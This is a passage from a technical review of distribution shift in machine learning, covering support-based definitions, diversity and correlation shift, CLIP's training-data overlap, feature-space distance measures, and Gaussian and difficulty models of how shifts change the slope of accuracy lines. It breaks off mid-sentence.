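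Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull should be drawn in a more suitable space. The experiments used small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 128 values in the last hidden layer. A second network compressed these values to as few as four or eight numbers with little loss of accuracy. In these compressed spaces, nearly all test images lay inside the training hull. With 16 numbers, only about half did, so hull membership could be compared with distance to the nearest training image as a predictor of mistakes. Distance predicted them more reliably.

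The compression makes the first result less convincing, because reducing the number of dimensions can itself create the appearance of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions hide this. Whether a point is inside the hull therefore depends on the coordinates, whereas any continuous and reversible change of coordinates preserves whether it is in the support. The second result is more useful here because it favours a rule based on distance.

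### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, replace the yes-or-no question with two numbers. They separate the features that determine the label from other features z, such as the background, whose frequency or relation to the label may change. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. The set S contains the values of z that occur in only one of them, and T contains the values that occur in both. Then

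diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

where y runs over the labels. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift measures the probability that falls where the supports do not overlap. Correlation shift measures how much the link between z and the label changes where they do, and the square root reduces the weight of features that are rare in either distribution.

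*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* gives an example of the difference. In the training photographs, 90% of cats are indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, and the shift reverses these proportions. Every combination of animal and setting occurs in training, so the shift is in-support and the diversity shift is 0. If cats and dogs are equally common, half of the photographs are indoors both before and after the shift. But the probability that an indoor photograph shows a cat drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and the probability that it shows a dog rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Outdoor photographs change by the same amounts, so the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. This is still a covariate shift and, like the earlier example of cows on sand, it hurts a model that relies on the background.

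If all the training photographs show daytime and all the test photographs show night, the supports do not overlap. The diversity shift is then 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

However, some shifts don't change either number. If the mix of species is the same by day and by night at both wildlife reserves, the increase in night photographs leaves both numbers at 0, even though the model's accuracy falls by 15 points. This is a covariate shift with a diversity shift of 0 under Ye and colleagues' formulas, although *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

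Ye and colleagues estimate the two numbers by training a network to tell training examples from test examples, then estimating how densely each dataset fills the network's feature space. They count a region as unshared if the product of the two densities is close to zero, so where the support ends depends on the cutoff they choose.

Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit predicts its label in training and the association reverses at test time. ImageNet-V2 looks almost identical to ImageNet but had a non-trivial correlation shift.

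Camelyon17, the tissue dataset whose test data come from a new hospital, had mainly diversity shift. Miller and colleagues found widely scattered points on it, and Teney and colleagues found downward-sloping lines, although a dataset with this kind of shift should be a good place to see extrapolation flatten the line.

### Rare inputs and Gaussian noise

The exact definition draws a sharp boundary at a point where a model's behavior does not change sharply. Suppose 99.9% of cats in the training distribution are indoors instead of 90%. Outdoor cats are still in the support, but a training set with 500 cats will more often than not contain none of them. At 100%, an outdoor cat is an unseen combination, so the shift is formally out-of-support. A model trained on those 500 cats would probably behave the same way in both cases.

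Gaussian noise is an even harder case for the exact definition. A normal distribution gives every region positive probability, so if the training images contain Gaussian noise of any strength, every possible image is formally in the support. Doubling the noise is then an in-support shift, but in practice the training source would never produce the resulting images. With 3,072 pixel values and noise of standard deviation σ, the length of the noise vector is about 55σ and varies by only about 0.7σ from image to image. At double strength, the length is about 111σ, nearly 80 standard deviations above the training average. The guarantee for in-support shifts doesn't help either, because the ratio between the two densities is unbounded.

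*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* avoids these problems by counting an input as in-support if the training distribution could "reasonably" have produced it. By that standard, the doubled noise is out-of-support and the cats and dogs in swapped settings are in-support. The standard requires a judgement about what is reasonable. Natural shifts are also rarely purely in-support. Some sketches, for example, look much more like photographs than others, so some researchers sort test images individually.

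### Support depends on all the data a model has seen

Whether a shift counts as extrapolation depends on the support of all the data a model has learned from, not just its final training set. A model whose final training set contains only day photographs has probably still seen many night scenes if it was first pretrained on millions of web images.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* proves a simple version of this for logistic regression, when all the training inputs lie in a subspace of the input space. The training data alone determine the component of the final weights inside the subspace, and the component orthogonal to it keeps its initial value. Pretraining sets the initial weights, so it can change the model's behaviour outside the subspace but not within it.

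The best-known test case is CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Such images are mostly out-of-support for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP's training images come from the web and include many drawings and paintings.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether training images that closely match the test images explain CLIP's success. They combined about 200 million web images from the LAION collection with the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that resembled the test image more closely. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the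 remaining images.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Models trained only on ImageNet and equally accurate on its photographs would score roughly 14% on the sketches. CLIP still scored about 30 points higher, even though its closest remaining training images were no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet's.

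This result may not show that CLIP extrapolates well, because the deletion removed only images that resembled particular test images, not the whole style. It would remove a close match to a test sketch of a dog but could leave sketches of other things.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, then removed the style itself. They labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether fine texture was preserved. They trained classifiers on some of these labels and used them to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the web collection. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's pruned dataset were renditions.

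They then trained CLIP on four datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

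With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as models trained on equally large web samples. Their accuracy on natural images was nearly the same. The classifiers that selected the natural images were set to 98% precision, so about a million of the 57 million may not be natural images. Any renditions among them would probably raise accuracy on renditions, so the true effect of removing renditions from training may be slightly larger.

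The same test set can lie within the support of one model's training data and outside that of another's. The models trained only on natural images had much lower effective robustness on renditions than those trained on the full web collection, but about the same on natural test sets. An accuracy plot that pools the two groups therefore mixes interpolation with extrapolation.

A model can be less accurate on an unseen combination of class and style than on a wholly unseen style. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of photographs and other styles, then tested it on sketches of certain classes. When the training data included several other styles but no sketches, accuracy was 30.1%. It fell to 28.1% when they added sketches of some of the other classes on the list of possible answers.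 They suspected that the model had learned to label every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the added sketches instead showed classes outside the list, and to 44.3% when the training data included sketches of the tested classes.

Retraining a large model for every such test takes a lot of compute. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead fine-tunes CLIP to forget the styles in one dataset while keeping its general knowledge. This takes less compute, but it is less certain that the model has lost what it learned from those styles. *ICONIC-444* (2026) uses industrial images of a kind that is rare or absent in public web collections, so they should be outside CLIP's support from the start.

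The same problem arises with language models. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of overlap between training and test data, which are exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and other items from the same source. Removing exact copies and even close paraphrases still leaves the test in-support if the training data include enough other material from that source.

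## Ways to measure how large a shift is

Testing whether bigger shifts flatten the accuracy line requires a measure of shift size. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same two shifts in opposite orders.

### Severity levels

For artificial corruptions, the simplest measure is the strength setting. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severity levels. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather (such as fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation). CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

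Severity levels put the versions of one corruption in order, but level 3 of one corruption is not the same size as level 3 of another. AlexNet, an early neural network, mislabels 43.5% of clean ImageNet images. Averaged over the five levels, its error is 56.5% when the corruption changes brightness and 92.3% when it adds impulse noise, a coloured form of salt-and-pepper noise. To make scores more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's total error on each corruption by AlexNet's:

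corruption error = Σ_s E(model, s) / Σ_s E(AlexNet, s)

where E is the error rate and s runs over the five levels. This adjusts the models' scores but leaves the levels themselves as they were.

The same level can also affect accuracy differently depending on the type of corruption. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from level 3, but shot noise, which is similarly grainy, did so only from level 4. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object. When that happens, the image no longer supports its original label, so the shift is arguably no longer a covariate shift.

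*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on corrupted 32×32 images, the size used in CIFAR-10, do not predict robustness on larger images. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaces preset corruption levels with settings sampled across the full range of visible change, and checks that coverage with an image-quality metric. This scale is finer, but it only works for corruptions that someone can generate.

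### Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Natural shifts have no strength setting, so researchers usually compare the *features* of the two datasets. Features are the internal values that a network computes for each input, often in its next-to-last layer. They turn each dataset into a cloud of points, and a *feature-space distance* measures how much the two clouds differ.

The *Fréchet distance* uses only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each cloud:

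FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both clouds are Gaussian, this is the square of the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, it becomes

FD = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on the training data, and mean 13 and standard deviation 4 on the shifted data. The Fréchet distance is 3² + 2² = 13, and the Wasserstein distance is √13, or about 3.6. Moving each value x to 13 + 2(x − 10) turns the first distribution into the second with the smallest possible average squared move, which is 13. For example, a value of 10 moves 3 units and a value of 12 moves 5.

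Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes, and their Fréchet distance is then zero. For example, a feature that equals −1 or +1 with equal probability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, just like a standard normal. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can tell them apart. It uses a *kernel* k, a function that scores how similar two points are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

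where x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution, and y and y′ from the other. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the three terms here are 0.568, 0.577 and 1.101, so MMD² is about 0.044. This kernel is *characteristic*, which, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) explains, means that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

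Simpler kernels lack this property. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) uses a linear version of MMD, which is the distance between the two mean feature vectors. It equals 3 in the Gaussian example, and would be 0 if only the standard deviation had changed.

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, so estimates from small datasets are poor. *Appreciate the View* (2025) notes that MMD on CLIP features needs fewer samples than the usual form of Fréchet distance. According to *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), MMD also has unbiased estimators with known sampling behaviour, so researchers can test whether a measured distance could be due to chance. But the computation MMD requires grows with the square of the number of examples. *TRIG* (2026) therefore prefers the sliced Wasserstein distance,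 which compares the clouds along random one-dimensional projections. It needs no Gaussian assumption and is much faster to compute on large datasets.

### Why the network and layer matter

Multiplying all of a network's features by ten would raise the squared Fréchet distance in the example from 13 to 1,300, even though the data had not changed. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, encountered this problem when they combined distances from many layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Features with large values, such as those in the first layer, dominated the total. They solved it by dividing each feature by its standard deviation on the training data. In the example, this gives 13/4 = 3.25 at either scale.

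Even after rescaling, the distance depends on the layer where it is measured. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues found the largest distances in early and late layers. They suggest that the early layers reflect superficial changes, such as brightness or contrast, and the late layers more abstract ones. Distances measured at different layers of the same network can therefore rank the same two shifts differently.

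Networks also differ in what their features represent. If a network's features do not depend on colour, its feature-space distance for a pure change of colour is zero, even though the change might greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that relies on colour. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), which covers models that answer questions about images, reports that distances vary with the type of feature and the fine-tuning method. Comparing shifts on one scale therefore requires the same network and layer for all of them, and that network may still be unrepresentative of some other models in the plot.

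### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

Another approach is to train a *domain classifier* to tell original examples from shifted ones. If the datasets are equally large and the classifier can do no better than 50% error, they look the same to it. Guillory and colleagues convert the error into a *proxy A-distance*:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2 × error)

This measure runs from 0 when the classifier's error is 50% to 2 when its error is zero. Another measure is the classifier's AUC, which runs from 0.5 to 1 and is the probability that the classifier ranks a random shifted example above a random original one.

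Both scales have a maximum value, which is a problem for large shifts. The table gives the best possible results for two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 1.

| Gap between the means | Lowest possible error | Proxy A-distance | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.77 | 1 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 1.37 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.91 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.003% | 2.00 | 64 |
| 16 | almost 0 | 2.00 | 256 |

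Once the datasets are fully separable, moving them further apart cannot raise the score. With many features, even shifts that look small can make the datasets nearly separable. If 512 independent features each move by 0.2 standard deviations, the best classifier has an error of about 1.2%. A timestamp in the corner of every shifted photograph could also make the datasets separable without making the animals harder to recognise.

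Domain classifiers are poorly suited to testing the claim about extrapolation because their score has a maximum. If the supports do not overlap, a good enough classifier can separate the datasets perfectly, so every such shift gets the same maximum score. The score therefore cannot rank these shifts by size, though it may help find the edge of the support.

### Distance to the nearest training example

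Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, define the intensity of a shift as the share of its support that lies outside the training support. They cannot compute this for real images, so they use the average distance from each shifted example to its nearest training example:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/M) Σ_x min_y d(x, y)

where x runs over the M shifted examples, y over the training examples, and d is a distance between two inputs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use a similar measure, the cosine similarity between CLIP features, and found that CLIP's accuracy on test images correlates strongly with their similarity to the nearest training image.

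This measure is closest to the idea of leaving the training support. Suppose one feature equals 0 for every day photograph and 10 for every night photograph in the two wildlife reserves. The table compares the change in the share of night photographs with a shift that keeps the shares the same but raises every feature value by 2.

| Shift | Fréchet distance | Proxy A-distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
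|---|---|---|---|
| Night photographs rise from 10% to 70% | 38.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Every feature value rises by 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |

The in-support shift is almost ten times as large as the out-of-support shift when measured by Fréchet distance, but it is smaller by the other two measures. A plot of slope against Fréchet distance could therefore show no decline even if extrapolation flattens the line.

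Nearest-neighbour distance shrinks as the training set grows, even if the training distribution stays the same, and it is usually above zero for fresh data from the original source. A fair comparison therefore needs a fixed training set and an unshifted baseline. The choice of d also matters because, as Friedman and Chowers point out, two images can have very different pixel values and still show very similar objects.

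### The accuracy drop as a measure of size

Some researchers call a shift large when it lowers accuracy a lot. This measures harm directly, but using it to predict accuracy is circular.

If one end of the accuracy line is fixed at chance, the accuracy drop nearly determines the slope, so using the drop to predict the slope is nearly circular. Measuring the drop on a reference model outside the plot, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet, weakens this connection but does not remove it, because models tend to make similar mistakes.

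### How well distances predict accuracy

Within one kind of shift, distances can predict accuracy well. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on 12 classes of everyday objects. They then made thousands of labelled test sets by pasting the digits or objects onto new backgrounds and applying random transformations, such as rotations or brightness changes. For both classifiers, the rank correlation between a test set's Fréchet distance and the classifier's accuracy on it was about −0.91.

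They fitted a line to these synthetic sets and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets.

| Real dataset | Predicted accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 26.3 | 25.5 |
| USPS (digits) | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal (objects) | 83.9 | 86.1 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| Caltech (objects) | 79.8 | 93.4 |

Caltech's plain backgrounds put it far from the training photographs but make its objects easy to recognise. When Deng and Zheng gave a neural network the mean and covariance information as well as the distance, its prediction for Caltech rose to 89.4%, and its prediction for USPS was almost exactly right. How a dataset differs evidently matters, and a single distance discards that information.

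Schneider and colleagues found something similar for corruptions. Their distance measure compares the mean and variance of each feature on clean and corrupted images, as recorded by the network's batch-normalisation layers. For each family of ImageNet-C corruptions, they fitted a line to the five severity levels of one extra corruption, then used it to predict ResNet-50's error on the family's other corruptions.

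| Family | Points of error per unit of distance | Predicted average error (%) | Actual average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 37.6 | 54.5 | 64.9 |
| Digital | 37.2 | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Noise | 24.7 | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| Weather | 25.8 | 42.9 | 53.9 |

The average prediction was too optimistic in every family. The lines also differ a lot between families. At a distance of 2, the blur line gives an error of about 74%, while the noise line gives about 51%.

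Schneider and colleagues also replaced the network's stored means and variances with those of the corrupted images. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, so the differences captured by the distance cause some of the lost accuracy. The same correction raised accuracy on ObjectNet by only about 2 points and left the error on ImageNet-A above 99%. Distances based on means and variances may miss much of what makes those two datasets hard.

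Guillory and colleagues tested whether the relationship between distance and accuracy drop holds for different kinds of shift. For each of 12 ImageNet models, they fitted a line to this relationship on 11 corruptions, then used it to predict accuracy on eight other corruptions and on six natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

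| Basis of the prediction | Other corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No change in accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Linear MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Domain classifier, AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Domain classifier, proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

With lines fitted on corruptions, all the distances worked well on new corruptions but much worse on natural shifts, where the proxy A-distance did worse than assuming no drop. Guillory and colleagues think the domain-classifier predictions overfitted to the corruptions. But when they fitted the lines on natural shifts and tested them on corruptions, the average error for the Fréchet distance was only about 5 points.

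The best method on natural shifts, *difference of confidences*, subtracts the model's average confidence in its top answer on the shifted data from its average on the original data. It uses the model's outputs rather than a distance between inputs. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also estimates accuracy from a model's outputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares confidence with a simple feature-space distance on individual images, using one CIFAR-10 network and no shift. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.923, against 0.822 for the distance.

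Newer comparisons mostly find that larger distances go with worse performance, but the strength of the relationship varies:

- *FRAMES-VQA* reports correlations with performance of −0.63 for distances between questions, −0.74 for images and −0.78 for the two combined.
- *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) examines climate emulators, which are networks that imitate climate simulations. It compares the increase in their error with the energy distance, a relative of MMD. The correlation was 0.57 for northern mid-latitudes but 0.21 for emulators in the September-to-November training group.
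- *TabMF* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.93 between its distance and the average accuracy drop on nine tasks with tabular data. With only nine points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99.
- *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures shifts between groups of prompts for language models. Models trained on the shifted prompts lost 73% of comparisons, on average, with models trained on matching ones.

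A large distance can also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from two new sites, both far from the original data. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one site and did not fall substantially at the other. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports two more harmless shifts, in income and hospital readmission data. It points out that distances have no sign, so they cannot distinguish a shift that makes the task harder from one that makes it easier.

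### From one model's accuracy to the slope

A distance that perfectly predicts one model's accuracy may still provide no information about the slope across models, because a steep accuracy line and a flat one can pass through the same point.

What matters for the slope is whether stronger models lose accuracy faster than weaker ones as the distance grows. Suppose two models have in-distribution accuracies x₁ and x₂, and lose c₁ and c₂ points per unit of distance D. Then the raw slope between them is

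raw slope = 1 − D(c₂ − c₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Here are three cases for models that start at 80% and 90%.

| Points lost per unit, 80% model | Points lost per unit, 90% model | Raw slope at D = 2 | Raw slope at D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Distance predicts each model's accuracy perfectly in all three cases, but the line flattens only in the last one.

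Friedman and Chowers measured how quickly accuracy falls as the shift grows, using realistic images from a generative model, which let them control the shift. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to nearest-neighbour distance. They call the rate of decline the "robustness slope". It describes one model across many shifts, unlike the slope of the accuracy line, which describes many models on one shift.

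In one of their experiments, training with *augmentation*, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, made every model more accurate in-distribution and reduced its rate of decline. By the formula above, the raw slope between a model trained without augmentation and the same model trained with it would rise with distance rather than flatten. But augmentation also widens the range of inputs a model has seen, so the same shift may require less extrapolation from the augmented model.

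## Mathematical models of how a shift changes the slope

Several mathematical models derive the slope from assumptions about the data and the classifiers, and they disagree about whether extrapolation flattens the accuracy line.

### Two Gaussian classes

Miller and colleagues study a problem with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs with label +1 follow a Gaussian distribution centered at a point μ in d-dimensional space, and inputs with label −1 follow one centered at −μ. Both distributions have standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ labels an input x as +1 if θ·x is positive and −1 if it is negative.

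Only the direction of θ affects the prediction, so let u be the unit vector in that direction. The product y(u·x) is normal with mean u·μ and standard deviation σ, and the classifier is right whenever it is positive. This gives

in-distribution accuracy = Φ(u·μ / σ)

so the probit value is z = u·μ / σ.

The shift changes the data in three ways. It multiplies the class centre by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ:

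μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Putting these into the formula for accuracy gives the probit value after the shift:

z′ = (α/γ) z + (β/(γσ)) u·Δ

The first term is a straight line through 50% on both axes, with probit slope α/γ. The second is the classifier's deviation from that line. Because the training data contain no information about Δ, u·Δ is the overlap between a fixed direction and a random one, which is typically about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ,

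|z′ − (α/γ) z| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

For N classifiers at once, 2/δ becomes 2N/δ. The logarithm grows so slowly that even a large collection stays near the line.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with d = 100,000, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and a μ of length 1. These values give a typical deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale. Logistic and ridge regression closely followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests did too, although the theorem does not cover them.

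The next table compares the simulated slope of 0.7 with a much flatter one.

| Probit slope | 80% model after the shift | 95% model after the shift | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 15.0 |
| 0.7 | 72.2% | 87.5% | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 56.7% | 62.9% | 6.2 |

The slope is 0.2 if the class centres move to a fifth of their original distance from the origin, or if the noise becomes five times as strong. The better model's lead in percentage points is unchanged at a slope of 0.7 but shrinks by more than half at a slope of 0.2.

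### Why support and distance do not set the slope

Both distributions are Gaussian, so every shift in this model is in-support by the exact definition. The slope can still be any positive number, so support alone does not determine it.

Using a practical definition of support instead does not help much. In the simulation, the class centre moves 9.5 standard deviations along μ and about 16 along Δ. The training source would almost never produce such inputs, but the slope is still 0.7.

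If α and γ are both 1, the shift only moves the class centres along Δ. With β = 0.5, a domain classifier could tell the two datasets apart almost perfectly, but the slope is still exactly 1, and the accuracy of a model at 95% typically changes by no more than about half a percentage point. The models give this direction almost no weight, so moving the data along it increases the distance between the datasets and scatters the accuracies slightly, but doesn't flatten the line.

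This result requires Δ to be independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues replaced Δ with −0.03 times one classifier's direction u. This shift was much smaller than the independent one, about half a standard deviation, but it lowered that classifier's probit value by 0.47. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the original data would then score about 75% on the shifted data instead of 87.5%.

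Extra training data can also break the independence, this time in a way that helps accuracy under the shift. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a distribution resembling the shifted one, shifted accuracy rose and in-distribution accuracy fell. Each amount of extra data produced its own roughly straight line. Pretrained models might follow a separate line on some real datasets for a similar reason.

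### Pure covariate shift

Most shifts in the Gaussian model also change how likely each label is for a given input. Before the shift, the probability that an input x has label +1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−2 μ·x / σ²))

After the shift, μ′ and σ′ replace μ and σ. The two probabilities are equal for every x only if μ′/σ′² = μ/σ², which requires β = 0 and α = γ². The slope α/γ is then γ.

With γ = 2, the class centres are four times as far from the origin, while the noise doubles. A model with 80% accuracy rises to 95.4%, and one with 95% rises to 99.95%. With γ = 0.5, the same models fall to 66.3% and 79.5%. Spreading the data outwards steepens the line because the inputs end up farther from the boundary, where their labels are clearer, while pulling the data inwards flattens it because more inputs land where the classes overlap.

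This is the opposite of the claim about extrapolation. It depends heavily on assuming that the true boundary is a flat plane that continues unchanged beyond the training data, so a linear classifier extrapolates correctly. If the boundary curved outside the training range, a classifier could be accurate inside that range and wrong beyond it.

The condition α = γ² is also strict, since it keeps the exact probability of each label the same. If only the more likely label has to stay the same, β = 0 is enough, and the slope can again be any positive number.

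### Noise on unevenly spread data

Suppose the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Σ around each class centre. If a corruption adds Gaussian noise of variance τ² in every direction, a classifier's probit value becomes

z′ = z / √(1 + τ²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ))

When the original spread is equal in all directions, the fraction is τ²/σ² for every classifier, and the points lie on a line with slope 1/√(1 + τ²/σ²). The slope is 0.71 when the added noise is as strong as the original spread (τ = σ), 0.45 when it is twice as strong, and 0.32 when it is three times as strong. The slope falls steadily as the shift grows, with no sudden drop at any edge of the support.

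When the variance differs between directions, the fraction of its probit value that a classifier keeps depends on which directions it uses. Miller and colleagues simulated 500 coordinates, of which 490 had variance 0.5 and ten had variance 0.005, then added noise of variance 0.125. A classifier that used only the high-variance coordinates would keep 89% of its probit value, so an accuracy of 95% would fall to about 93%. One that used only the ten low-variance coordinates would keep 20%, and the same starting accuracy would fall to about 63%.

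Classifiers that mix the two kinds of coordinate fall in between, so the points form a cloud. The fitted slope may also decrease, because low-variance coordinates are useful in-distribution but easily disrupted by noise. In the simulation, the linear models that did well on the shifted data were those with a strong penalty on squared weights, which limits ‖θ‖.

Noise with the same shape as Σ affects every classifier in the same proportion, so the model predicts a clean line. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 with noise matched to the covariance of its images.

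### Image difficulty

Recht and colleagues model the difficulty of the inputs rather than the inputs themselves. Each image has a difficulty t, each model has a skill s, and the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). Difficulty is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, so σ now measures the spread of difficulty, not noise in the inputs.

To find a model's accuracy, let Z be a standard normal variable. Φ(s − t) is the probability that Z is below s − t, or equivalently that Z + t is below s. Since Z + t is normal with mean m and variance 1 + σ²,

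accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(1 + σ²))

The same formula holds after the shift, with mean m′ and spread σ′. Eliminating s gives a straight line on probit axes:

z′ = √((1 + σ²)/(1 + σ′²)) z + (m − m′)/√(1 + σ′²)

The slope depends only on the spread of difficulty in the original set and in the shifted set. If every image becomes harder by the same amount, the line drops without flattening. If the spread rises from 1 to 2, the slope is 0.63, and if it rises from 1 to 7, the slope is 0.2. If difficulty is more uniform in the shifted set than in the original, the slope is above 1.

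Setting the original spread to 1 makes it possible to convert the measured probit lines for two rebuilt test sets into difficulties.

| Test set | Measured slope | Measured intercept | Implied spread after the shift | Implied rise in mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 1.11 | 0.46 |

On this reading, ImageNet-V2 has the larger rise in average difficulty but the smaller rise in spread, so its line is steeper. The starting spread of 1 is arbitrary, and other values would fit the lines equally well.

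Recht and colleagues warn against treating this model as the true explanation. Miller and colleagues object that nobody knows what property of an image "difficulty" represents, and add that neither this model nor their own predicts which real shifts will produce a line. The difficulty model also does not account for support. An out-of-support shift would flatten the line if it left some images easy and made others nearly unrecognisable, but not if it made all of them harder by the same amount.

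Recht and colleagues earlier used a simpler model with only easy and hard images, in which the shift changes the share of each. The model gives a straight line on percentage axes. If every model labels all the easy images correctly, the raw slope is the new share of hard images divided by the old share. Raising that share from 20% to 34% gives a slope of 1.7, even though the shift introduces no new kind of image.

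### Hard and easy shifts in regression

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derive a line for squared error instead of accuracy. Their models are networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a linear function of the input, with added noise in the training labels. They calculate the exact error in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, training examples and random features all grow in fixed proportion.

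They rank shifts by comparing training and test variance along the principal directions of the training data. Let λ and r be the training and test variance along one of these directions. A shift is *hard* if r/λ never increases as λ increases and the total test variance is at least as large as the total training variance. It is *easy* if r/λ never decreases as λ increases and the total test variance is at most as large as the total training variance. Hard shifts thus put relatively more of the test variance where the training data varied least.

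Ordinary linear regression shows why this matters. With n input dimensions, m training examples and label noise of variance v,

test error = v × n/(m − n − 1) × average of r/λ

Suppose half of the directions have a training variance of 4 and the other half have a training variance of 1. Without a shift, the average of r/λ, the ratio of test variance to training variance, is 1. If the test data swap the two variances, the average rises to 2.125. If the test variances are 4.5 and 0.5 instead, the average falls to 0.81, so this shift reduces the error. Neither shift changes the total variance, and both are in-support by the exact definition.

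For networks with different numbers of random features, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that

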